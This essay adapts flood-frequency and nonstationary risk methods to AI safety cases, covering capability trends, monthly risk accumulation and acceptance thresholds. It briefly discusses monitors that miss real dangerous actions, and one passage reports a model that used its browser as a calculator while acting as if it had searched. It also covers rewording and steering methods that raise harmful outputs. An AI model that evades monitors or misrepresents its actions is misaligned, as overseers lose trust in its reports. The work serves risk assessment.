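The US government's guideline for estimating flood frequency is *Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency* (England and colleagues, 2018), known as Bulletin 17C. Its standard method assumes stationarity, and the guideline calls for records from periods when conditions in the river basin were fairly constant.

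Bulletin 17C allows exceptions. Where there is enough scientific evidence to quantify the effect of climate on flood risk, analysts should include that effect, for example by letting the parameters vary over time. They must document and justify whatever method they use. The burden of proof therefore falls on the analyst who wants to model a change.

A reviewer of AI systems can't copy that rule exactly. Capabilities grow much faster than flood risk, and if the risk is rising, assuming a constant rate makes a system look safer than it is. The reviewer can still require a known cause before extrapolating a trend, but needs a more cautious default when nobody knows the cause.

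### Three options for an AI safety case

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a test much like the one on flood records. The research group fitted several curves to each of four measures of AI capability and compared how well the curves predicted data not used to fit them. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. The simplest curve was a straight line that rises over time. The abilities of the best models clearly do not stay constant, so the plausible constants in AI are the rate of incidents from one deployed system or the speed of progress.

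The default should be **a constant rate refitted to recent data**, which is the updated constant from the flood test. The reviewer discards data from before any known break, such as a new model version, estimates the present rate from the rest, and repeats the estimate often. The reviewer does not need to know why the rate is changing, but the estimate quickly goes out of date. The invented agent's risk doubles every four months, so even a perfect measurement is too low by a factor of 1.19 after one month, 1.41 after two and 2 after four.

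Refitting the rate also requires data, and severe incidents alone would provide too little. At 0.1% a month, the agent would cause one about every 83 years on average. The developer would have to repeat its capability tests or count precursors, such as blocked attempts. Precursors are less serious events that happen often and whose rate helps estimate the risk of a rare harm.

**A rate tied to a measured cause.** The reviewer should use this option only if four things are true:

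- There is a reason to think the cause drives the risk, apart from the fact that both have been rising.
- Someone measures the cause regularly.
- The relationship between the cause and the risk holds on data kept back from fitting.
- Someone can predict or control the cause over the approval period.

The number of copies of the agent is a good candidate, since more copies mean more risk whatever the past trend. The developer can also cap the number, so it doesn't have to predict how many copies customers will want. A rival's progress is a much worse candidate, because the developer can neither control nor predict it.

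**Several scenarios without probabilities** suit cases where the risk may change a lot before the next measurement and experts disagree about why it is changing. The reviewer describes several ways the risk could develop, each with a stated mechanism, and approves the system only for a period in which the risk stays below the acceptance threshold in every scenario. The reviewer assigns no probabilities because, with a disputed cause and little data, they would be guesses.

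A safety case built on scenarios depends heavily on who chooses them. A developer could leave out the worst ones, and a cautious reviewer could add one so extreme that no system would pass. Asking for a mechanism behind each scenario helps with both problems, but people can still disagree about which mechanisms are plausible.

### A trend that broke in 2026

A recent change in OpenAI's training results shows how hard it can be to choose among these options. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) published the company's figures and proposed that developers use loss to compare models and to inform shared safety standards.

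*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) is an analysis by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It covers 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5, whose loss OpenAI had measured on a fixed sample of text from its own code. METR fitted two straight lines to the losses, meeting in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

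Extending the earlier line would have badly underestimated progress in 2026, but extending the new line isn't safe either. In the LessWrong discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a commenter objected to similar reasoning about an earlier trend, because a line that may bend has an extra parameter and so will nearly always fit better than a straight one. The slope after the bend is also uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now puts the speed-up at about four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

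Progress was uneven even in the slow period, and the fitted line for those years averages a large drop and a long plateau. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. That drop of 0.08 equals more than three and a half years of progress at the fitted rate of 0.022 a year. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) then reports little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later.

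### Competing explanations for the break

Whether the new pace will last depends on its cause, and there are at least three explanations. One is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, it then applied two years of research at once in a model from about March 2026, and followed that with a series of larger training runs on computing power it already had. gw does not claim to be certain, but treats this as the leading explanation. If gw is right, the pace should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

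Alternatively, AI systems may have begun to speed up AI research, in which case the pace could hold or increase. METR had found signs of this at Anthropic earlier in November. It estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thought AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. However, this finding concerned capabilities at a different company, so it is only indirect evidence about OpenAI's loss.

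The break could also be partly a measurement artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern, and Don't Worry About the Vase calls it possible but unlikely. OpenAI's sample of text was small, and its figures may not correct for a change in how its models split text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o, long before the break, so it could distort the earlier slope but would not easily explain a sudden drop in February 2026.

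Anthropic's figures are inconclusive. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The change may be clearer for OpenAI partly because its loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. This fits the idea that OpenAI was catching up, but the companies used different data and their figures are not directly comparable.

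There was a similar dispute over an earlier break. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began growing 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. The blogger nostalgebraist looked at the companies separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* and found that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025.

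On this reading, Anthropic may have sped up because it adopted large-scale training of reasoning models later than other companies, not necessarily because AI helped with coding. The industry-wide trend mixes companies that sped up at different times, so a reviewer assessing one developer's system should look at that developer's own record, as an engineer uses the gauge on the river in question.

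### Choosing an option for pretraining loss

Loss looks like a promising measured cause. Developers can measure it for every model, and Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149.

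Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measures how much capability improvement is not reflected in loss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, capability scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models.

According to Techkoll, neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's shows a break at the time corresponding to the break in OpenAI's loss. METR hypothesizes that models also differ in how well they use extra output to work through a problem, which would let capabilities grow while loss barely moves.

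Loss therefore fails two of the four conditions for a measured cause, because it is too loosely related to capability, let alone to the risk of harm, and nobody can confidently predict it over an approval period. A refitted constant would work if the developer measured each new model and reviewed its safety case, but for a longer approval the reviewer needs scenarios.

Suppose a safety case depends on tests of a model with a loss of 0.76, the level at which OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. The table shows how long the fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take. The middle three rows use METR's main fit and its range of four to ten times the old pace. The last row is a hypothetical case of faster research that doubles the main estimate.

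| Scenario | Fall in loss per year | Time to reach 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has finished catching up and the old pace returns | 0.022 | 33 months |
| The new pace continues, low estimate | 0.088 | 8 months |
| The new pace continues, main estimate | 0.156 | 5 months |
| The new pace continues, high estimate | 0.220 | 3 months |
| AI research doubles the main estimate | 0.312 | 2 months |

A reviewer who accepts all five scenarios could let the approval run for about two months before requiring new evidence, and one who rejects the last scenario could allow three. To justify 33 months, the developer would have to show that OpenAI had been catching up and had now finished, which the published data do not establish. Even the two-month limit covers only changes that appear in the loss, so the reviewer would also have to repeat the capability tests after any substantial new round of reinforcement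 learning.

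## Estimate a risk that grows during deployment

All three options give the reviewer a chance of harm for each month or year of the approval, and under the last two that chance can vary from month to month. The reviewer then has to combine these chances into one figure for the whole period, which requires only a small change to the flood formula from the first section.

### Adding up a changing risk

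Write p_t for the chance of a flood in year t. Each year now has its own factor, so the chance of at least one flood in n years is

1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n).

If every p_t is the same, this is the old formula. Suppose instead that the yearly chance of a flood over a levee rises evenly from 1% in the first year to 3% in the thirtieth. The thirty factors run from 0.99 down to 0.97, and their product is about 0.55. The chance of at least one flood in thirty years is therefore about 45%, compared with 26% if the yearly chance stays at 1%.

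As long as the chances are small, the total risk depends almost entirely on their sum. An engineer could put the average, 2%, into the old formula and still get about 45%. The order doesn't matter either, so a risk that fell from 3% to 1% would give the same total.

The formula holds even if floods in different years are not independent, as long as p_t is a hazard rate, the chance of the event in one unit of time given that it has not yet happened. This matters because real floods tend to cluster. *Modelling the clustering of extreme events for short-term risk assessment* (Towe, Tawn and colleagues, 2019) describes the Devon village of Harbertonford, which flooded 21 times in 60 years, including six times between 1998 and 2000. With hazard rates, the formula gives the exact chance of a first event, but not how soon a second might follow. After a first severe incident with an AI agent, the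 reviewer would need a new estimate, because other copies may share whatever flaw caused it.

### A flood distribution that moves

To get p_t for each future year, engineers let the curve they fit to flood peaks change over time. They usually start from the generalised extreme value distribution, which extends the Gumbel distribution. It puts the chance that the peak in year t stays below a flow x at

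G_t(x) = exp(−[1 + k(x − m_t)/s_t]^(−1/k)).

m_t sets where the curve sits in year t, and s_t sets how widely the peaks spread. The shape parameter k controls how quickly very large floods become rarer, and as k approaches zero the formula becomes the Gumbel distribution. The formula applies where the term in square brackets is positive. For a levee that holds flows up to x, the chance of a flood over the top in year t is p_t = 1 − G_t(x).

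The engineer then chooses how m_t and s_t change. They might rise linearly over time, or follow a measured cause such as the area of paved land. Engineers usually hold k constant, because even a long record contains few floods large enough to help estimate it.

On the imaginary river from the first section, m was 1,000 cubic metres per second, s was 250, and the levee held 2,150. If m rises evenly to 1,277 over thirty years and s stays the same, the yearly chance of a flow over the levee again goes from 1% to 3%, but the thirty-year chance is 42.5%, slightly lower than before. It is lower because a steady rise in flood size makes the chance of passing a fixed level grow by a constant percentage each year, so more of the growth comes late.

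The frequency of events can change as well as their size. *Hurricane Simulation and Nonstationary Extremal Analysis for a Changing Climate* (Carney, Kantz and Nicol, 2021) models the yearly rate of long-lived Atlantic storms as a·e^(bt), where a is the rate at the start of the record, b is the growth rate and t is the number of years since the start. An earlier model used a fixed 5.45 storms a year. The invented agent's risk has the same exponential form. Researchers disagree about whether the rise in storms is real, because ships were once too sparse to report every storm. Carney and colleagues found that the trend continued after 1965, when the density of shipping should have been steady. A developer that improves its monitoring could likewise record more incidents even if they happen no more often.

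### Two return periods for the same risk

Under stationarity, when the yearly chance of a flood stays constant, the flood's return period is both the average wait until the next such flood and the number of years over which one such flood is expected. Once the yearly chance changes, these two numbers differ, and hydrologists have proposed each as the new definition of return period.

The expected waiting time weights each year by the chance that the first flood comes in that year. Dell'Aira, Cancelliere and Meier (2025), in *Generalizations of Langbein's Formula under Non-Stationarity, Mixed Populations, and Over- or Under-Dispersion*, give it as a sum that begins

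1 × p_1 + 2 × p_2(1 − p_1) + 3 × p_3(1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) + …

and continues for ever. Its value depends on the year in which the count begins.

Rootzén and Katz (2013), in *Design Life Level*, object that the sum also depends on what happens after the structure is gone. For a hypothetical dike whose flood distribution shifts a little each year, they calculated that the expected wait for a flood above 11.5 metres was 251 years if the shift continued indefinitely and 788 years if it stopped after fifty. The chance of such a flood during those fifty years was 5% in both cases.

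The rival definition adds up the yearly chances of an event until they reach 1, which gives the period over which the expected number of events is one. The result doesn't depend on later years, but the level of risk is fixed by the definition rather than chosen. If each yearly chance is small, the chance of at least one event in that period is always about 63%. Rootzén and Katz call that completely unacceptable where an event would be a catastrophe.

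The agent example shows both problems. If the agent's monthly chance of a severe incident starts at 0.1% and keeps doubling every four months, the expected wait for the first incident is about 27 months. If the growth stops after a year, the expected wait is about 155 months, even though the risk during that year is the same. If the growth never stops, the expected number of incidents reaches one after about 30 months.

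Cheng and colleagues note that people routinely mistake a return period for a waiting time, while planners need the chance of failure over a fixed period. The yearly chance of a flood is easier to keep using because, as Towe and colleagues point out, it still has a clear meaning when the climate is changing, though its value differs each year.

### The design life level

Rootzén and Katz propose dropping the return period and stating two things instead: the years during which the structure will be in use, and the acceptable chance of at least one failure in those years. The design life level is the size of event that has exactly that chance of being exceeded. The calculation has four steps:

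1. Fit a distribution for the largest event in each year, including any trend.
2. Multiply the yearly distributions together. The product, G_1(x) × G_2(x) × … × G_n(x), is the chance that no event in the whole period exceeds x.
3. Find the x at which this product equals one minus the acceptable chance.
4. Estimate the statistical error in the answer.

At their invented dike, water has a 5% chance of rising above 11.5 metres between 2015 and 2064. An engineer who assumed that conditions would stay as they were in 2015 would have built the dike to 10.9 metres, and the chance of a flood over the top in that period would have been about 6.5%. If the same 10.9-metre dike were in service from 2065 to 2114, the chance would be about 10%. Both periods last fifty years, so the engineer needs to know the dates of the design life as well as its length to estimate the risk.

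To keep the thirty-year chance on the imaginary river at 26% while m rises to 1,277, the engineer would need a levee that holds about 2,300 cubic metres per second instead of 2,150.

Rootzén and Katz also define a variant that limits the risk in the year when it is highest. A 12.0-metre dike would keep the chance of flooding below one in 1,000 in every year from 2015 to 2064. They recommend plotting the yearly chances too, since a sharp rise can be missed when only the total is given. In their data from Fort Collins, Colorado, the chance of a winter in which the temperature never fell below 24°F was negligible for 2021 and 2.1% for 2100.

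The estimates can be very uncertain. Rootzén and Katz fitted a trend to 75 years of winter rainfall at Manjimup in Western Australia. They estimated the daily rainfall with a 5% chance of being exceeded between 2011 and 2060 at 121 millimetres, with a standard error of 36. That error reflects only the limited data, not the possibility that the trend won't continue in a straight line.

### The agent over twelve months

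The reviewer can use the same method to calculate the chance of at least one severe incident between two dates. The reviewer doesn't need to solve for a height, because the event is already defined for the agent. Each row below starts from a monthly chance of 0.1% and uses the formula to combine twelve monthly chances.

| Growth in the monthly chance | Chance in month 12 | Chance of at least one incident in twelve months |
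|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 1.2% |
| Doubles every four months | 0.67% | 3.6% |
| Doubles every two months | 4.5% | 14% |

If the risk doubles every four months, more than half of the year's risk falls in the last four months. Over the ten months the reviewer in the first section approved, the chance is 2.4%, well over the 1% limit.

These figures assume that the chance of an event stays constant within each month, at its value on the first day. If the risk grows continuously, the reviewer can integrate a changing rate, λ(t), over the period to get a total, Λ. The chance of at least one event is then 1 − exp(−Λ). This raises the middle figure from 3.6% to 4.0% and the last from 14% to about 17%. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs, but a reviewer facing very fast growth should calculate by week instead of by month.

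### Where the starting rate comes from

The arithmetic is easier than finding a basis for the 0.1%. A flood engineer can use a gauge record, but the agent's developer has never seen a severe incident and needs another source.

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) recommend describing the steps that lead from the system to the harm, then estimating how likely each step is. They argue that most published work on AI risk stops at capability scores, which should be inputs to this kind of risk model. These scores do not measure how many people would attempt an attack, which targets they would choose, or how much damage they would do. For steps that nobody can measure, they suggest structured elicitation, a formal procedure for collecting experts' estimates and checking how well calibrated the experts are.

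The first step accounts for exposure, which here is the number of tasks the agent carries out. If it carries out N tasks in a month and each has a chance q of leading to a severe incident, the chance of at least one severe incident that month is 1 − (1 − q)^N. When this chance is small, it is almost exactly N × q. The table below shows how to calculate the agent's starting rate this way, again with invented numbers.

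| Input | Value at approval | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Copies in use | 1,000 | Measured: developer's logs |
| Tasks per copy per month | 1,000 | Measured: developer's logs |
| Chance that the agent takes a dangerous action in a task | 1 in 100,000 | Measured in simulated use, judged for real use |
| Chance that the monitor misses the action | 1 in 100 | Measured on staged attempts, judged for real ones |
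| Chance that a missed action causes a severe incident | 1 in 100 | Judged by experts |

The last three rows multiply to one in a billion per task. At a million tasks a month, the monthly chance is 0.1%. No developer could test a one-in-a-billion chance directly, so at least one of the steps will usually have to be estimated by judgement.

Splitting the risk this way also helps the developer estimate how fast it grows. If the number of tasks and the chance per task both double every eight months, the monthly risk doubles every four months. The developer can measure and limit the growth in tasks, but the growth in the chance per task is much harder to estimate because it may come from better attackers or new tools.

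Multiplying the probabilities can badly underestimate the risk if the steps are related. Touzet and colleagues criticise published estimates for neglecting such dependencies. A monitor might catch 99% of staged attempts but only 90% of real ones, because the situations that mislead the agent also mislead the monitor. That difference alone would raise the starting rate from 0.1% to 1%. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's mistake.

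### How well developers can predict ordinary misbehaviour

Developers have done the most to measure the third row of the table, the chance of a dangerous action per task. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a method at OpenAI. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counted how many replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compared the rates.

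Across three releases, the predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for a behaviour in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues had predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. They traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, which they think better engineering could reduce.

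For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as with the previous model. It did better mainly where rates had changed, giving the closer estimate for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

Rates also varied while a single model was in use. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, although OpenAI was updating the models' instructions during that time. A developer that measures a starting rate one week may therefore get a noticeably different figure a month later.

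The method can't detect the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in every 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The method also relies on users continuing to ask for the same kinds of things, but people may use a more capable model in new ways.

### Measuring and forecasting rare behaviour

A model that refuses a harmful request once may not refuse it every time, because it picks its words partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five fairly small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

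Generating 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of compute, so the researchers used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered version, and weighted each answer to correct for the change. If the altered model was 1,000 times more likely than the original to give a particular harmful answer, they counted that answer as one-thousandth of a case. This let them estimate chances of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's internals, which an outside reviewer of a closed model often lacks.

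A model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, will produce one harmful answer a day on average. But a chance measured for one request may not apply to the same request in different words. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised the chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

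Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used extreme-value theory to forecast, from a much smaller test, the worst queries a model would meet in deployment. For each test query, they estimated the chance p that the model would show a harmful behaviour, then looked at how the highest values of p grew with the number of queries.

In an invented example, the most dangerous 1 in 100 queries have a p of at least one in a million, and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 have a p of at least one in 10,000. The negative logarithm of p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. The method assumes that this logarithm will fall by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. It would then be 6.1 at 10,000 queries and 4.1 at 100,000, which correspond to a p of about 0.2% and 1.7%. The forecast therefore covers a deployment a hundred times larger than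 the test of 1,000 queries. The assumption comes from the upper tail of the Gumbel distribution, which engineers also fit to floods. In practice, Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest values.

The main tests of the method used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. The method used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the transformed values, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

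They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output across all queries, which is closer to what a safety case needs. The formula for this chance has the same form as the flood formula, with queries in place of years. Forecasts from 1,000 test queries were off by an average factor of about 20, measured on a logarithmic scale, compared with roughly 300 for the simpler method. The overall chance could be high even when no single query was very likely to produce a harmful output.

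An error of a factor of 20 is large for a safety case, although such a rough estimate is still useful for a behaviour that never appeared in testing. Most of these experiments also measured only the chance of one specific harmful sentence, because estimating the chance of any harmful answer would have required far more sampling. A smaller test that looked for useful instructions anywhere in the answer gave encouraging results.

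Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same source, which is the main limitation for a growing risk. Their method can therefore forecast what happens when N rises, but not what happens when attackers change their approach or the model gets new tools. Later work by Angell and colleagues gives better estimates of the chance for each query and makes similar forecasts for unseen queries, but it also draws both sets from one collection.

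Other methods also depend on the choice of queries. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search for rare behaviour in stages. For example, they find the most extreme tenth of responses, then search near the prompts that produced them for the most extreme tenth again. Three stages would reach behaviour that has a one in 1,000 chance of occurring. The method needs no access to the model's internals, and as few as 200 queries were enough to estimate how often models produced extremely long answers.

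The prompts, however, come from a mathematical procedure based on a second model's vocabulary, and changing the second model changed the estimated chances considerably. Eshra and colleagues say that the results are for comparing models under the same conditions and do not estimate how often the behaviour will occur in use. A developer that put such a figure in the third row of the agent's table would be misusing it.

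### What failure-free operation can support

Once a system is running, its operating record also becomes evidence. Engineers who assess nuclear protection systems and self-driving cars often have a long operating record with no failures, and want to know how much confidence it justifies.

A Bayesian assessor starts with a prior, a set of beliefs about how likely each possible failure rate is, and updates it as evidence comes in. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that the calculation requires a complete prior, which few assessors can justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies only a few beliefs, and the method finds the most pessimistic answer that any prior consistent with them would give.

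In a simple version, the assessor has confidence c that the chance of failure per task is at most a, and wants to claim that it is at most some larger number b. The worst prior puts all the good cases exactly at a and all the bad ones just above b. After n tasks without a failure, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

c(1 − a)^n / [c(1 − a)^n + (1 − c)(1 − b)^n].

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that an agent fails in at most one task in 10,000, and wants to claim that it fails in at most one in 1,000. After 1,000 tasks without a failure, confidence in the claim rises to at least 95.7%, and after 5,000 it reaches 99.9%. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends this approach to the worst-case chance that the software will keep running without failure, which is what a reviewer usually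 cares about.

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent and carry equal risk. If the 1,000 tasks were ten tasks repeated a hundred times each, with the same result every time, they would count as ten and confidence would rise only to 90.1%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how an assessor can include doubts about independence in the calculation. In their example of a nuclear safety system, ignoring those doubts could make the result extremely optimistic.

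Poor records can also mislead assessors. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, considered a self-driving car's safety monitor, whose log might count failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers. They found that an assessor who tried to use such data cautiously could still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. The same could happen with an AI agent's monitor if the developer recorded only the monitor's overall error rate.

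None of this deals with a rising failure rate. The model in the 2026 paper by Salako and Muhammad assumes a stable operational profile, meaning that the system keeps meeting the same mix of situations. This is the stationarity assumption again, and a pessimistic prior doesn't remove it. The method can support a claim about the version that built up the record, under the same conditions.

Applying the evidence to a changed system requires a further assumption. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that does this for self-driving cars by assuming the change improved the system. A new version of an AI model may be better at its job and more able to cause harm, so its developer would need separate evidence that it is at least as safe as the old one. Salako and Muhammad also describe a staged approach by Bishop and colleagues, in which safe operation on a small scale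 supports a somewhat larger deployment. This keeps early exposure low, but it requires that conditions not get worse between stages.

A good record can be misleading when risk is growing. If the agent's monthly chance of a severe incident keeps doubling every four months, it has a 96.4% chance of getting through its first year without one. After such a year, the chance of at least one severe incident in the second year is 26%.

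### Reporting a range

These inputs are too uncertain to justify a single figure such as 3.6%. The reviewer can instead vary the inputs that matter most and show every result. In the table below, the agent's starting rate varies by a factor of three in either direction. An error of that size is within the usual range that Williams and colleagues found for much more common behaviour, and the error for severe incidents could easily be larger.

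| Monthly chance at the start | No growth | Doubles every four months | Doubles every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 3.6% | 14% |
| 0.3% | 3.5% | 11% | 38% |

The results differ by a factor of about 100. Better testing before release would narrow the range from top to bottom, but only repeated measurement or a well-understood cause would narrow the range from left to right. In this example, the two ranges matter about equally.

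The middle cell understates the overall risk when the growth rate is uncertain, because fast growth adds far more risk than slow growth takes away. If a reviewer thought the three growth rates equally likely and trusted the starting rate of 0.1%, the overall chance would be 6.4%, compared with 3.6% in the middle cell. Where experts disagree about what is driving the growth, it is better to report the columns separately, without weights.

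A usable statement for the agent might read: "From 1 January to 31 December, the chance of at least one severe incident is 3.6% if risk doubles every four months, and between 1.1% and 11% if our starting estimate is wrong by a factor of three. If risk doubles every two months, the range is 4.5% to 38%. We measured the number of tasks. We estimated the rate of dangerous actions from simulated use, and experts judged how often a missed action would cause severe harm. The growth rates are assumptions."

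## State the acceptance threshold over a period

The statement for the agent gives the chance of harm between two dates. The acceptance threshold has to cover the same dates so the reviewer can compare them. Suppose the developer had instead promised that the chance of harm would be at most 0.1% a month, and had checked this only on the day of approval. The agent would have passed, and that result would still be the only one on file in the twelfth month, when the monthly chance of harm had reached 0.67%.

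The reviewer sets the limit over a period by specifying the harmful event, everything that counts towards the total, the first and last day, and the largest acceptable chance of at least one event in that period. For the agent, the limit could be: "From 1 January to 30 June, the chance of at least one severe incident across all copies must not exceed 1%." If the monthly chance starts at 0.1% and doubles every four months, the six-month total is 0.96%, so the agent narrowly passes. If the starting estimate is too low by a factor of three, the true total is 2.9%. The reviewer should therefore also specify whether the developer's middle estimate or a more cautious one must meet the limit.

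### Tolerable risk for dams

Dam owners usually set yearly limits. The US Bureau of Reclamation is responsible for 360 dams and dikes in the western United States whose failure could do serious harm. Its *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) set a yearly failure chance of 1 in 10,000 as the level above which the case for action grows. Where a failure would kill more than ten people, the level falls in proportion, so that expected deaths stay at or below 0.001 a year. For a dam whose failure would kill 100 people, the level is 1 in 100,000. The level stops falling at 1 in a million, because money spent making such a dam safer would do more good at a riskier one.

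The bureau justifies the first figure by comparing it with everyday risk. In 2019 the average US resident had about a 0.9% chance of dying from any cause. Living below a dam that adds a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 raises that chance by only about 1%, to about 0.91%.

Engineers don't apply these figures rigidly, because they can't distinguish a dam slightly above the line from one slightly below it. They write a "dam safety case", which checks the estimate against the dam's design, condition and performance. It can justify repairing a dam below the line or leaving alone one above it. Designers also may not use a low estimate to justify saving money by leaving out standard safety features. By the same rule, a developer whose agent was estimated at 0.4% against a limit of 1% could not switch off a monitor on the grounds that the agent was below the limit.

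Yearly figures work badly for short periods of unusual danger. During construction, the top of a dam may temporarily be ten feet lower than normal. The bureau does not accept a risk estimate below the threshold as proof that the precautions are sufficient. Its teams have plotted how the chance of failure changes through the year to find the months when the spillway must stay clear. A developer replacing an agent's monitoring system could likewise plot how the chance of failure changes over the weeks of the changeover.

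### The Dutch two-level standard

Dutch flood policy starts from the people behind the levees. Nobody there should have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood. ENW, a Dutch network of flood-protection experts, explains how officials convert this into a limit for a levee. A resident's yearly chance of dying is

chance of a flood × chance that a person caught in it dies × share of people who do not get out in time.

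If a flood kills 1% of the people caught in it and nobody gets out in time, the chance of a flood can be at most 1 in 1,000 a year. If 90% get out, the chance can be as high as 1 in 100 a year. Officials also calculated the flood chance that would minimise the combined cost of levees and flood damage, and they generally adopted the stricter of the two limits. In setting the limits, they allowed for the population and economic growth expected by 2050, according to the Eerste Kamer, the upper house of the Dutch parliament.

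Dutch law sets two values for each stretch of levee. The "lower limit" is the lowest permitted level of safety, meaning the highest permitted chance of a flood. The signalling value is stricter. A decree in force since January 2026, Staatsblad's *Besluit van 8 september 2025 tot wijziging van het Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving* (2025), adds a stretch in the province of Limburg with a lower limit of 1 in 100 a year and a signalling value of 1 in 300. For a lock complex at Limmel, the values are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 3,000. All 237 stretches have until 2050 to meet the standards, so the lower limit is not yet an absolute requirement.

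When the chance of a flood rises above the signalling value, the levee's manager must tell the minister. The manager can then register the strengthening work with a national programme, which ranks projects by urgency, and apply for a subsidy, according to the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2016). ENW explains that the gap between the signalling value and the maximum is meant to leave enough time to strengthen the levee before the chance of a flood reaches the maximum.

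The gap, though written as a probability, provides lead time, and how much depends on how fast the risk grows. Helpdesk Water's *Procedure beoordeling primaire waterkeringen* (2022) lists climate change, sinking land and ageing among the reasons a levee's chance of flooding changes. If these raised an imaginary levee's chance by 3% a year, the chance would take 37 years to go from 1 in 300 to 1 in 100. The agent's risk triples in just over six months, so a developer that copied the Dutch factor of three would have only that long to design, test and install a new safeguard.

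Google DeepMind's alert level for Gemini has a similar purpose, but without a measured growth rate its reviewers could not tell how much warning it gave.

The Dutch government first proposed to list only the signalling values and let readers derive each lower limit with a fixed factor. According to a Tweede Kamer document, the Council of State, which advises on legislation, asked for changes. The law now lists both values. A safety case should also state both the early warning and the limit, because people may otherwise mistake one for the other.

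### Capability thresholds in AI policy

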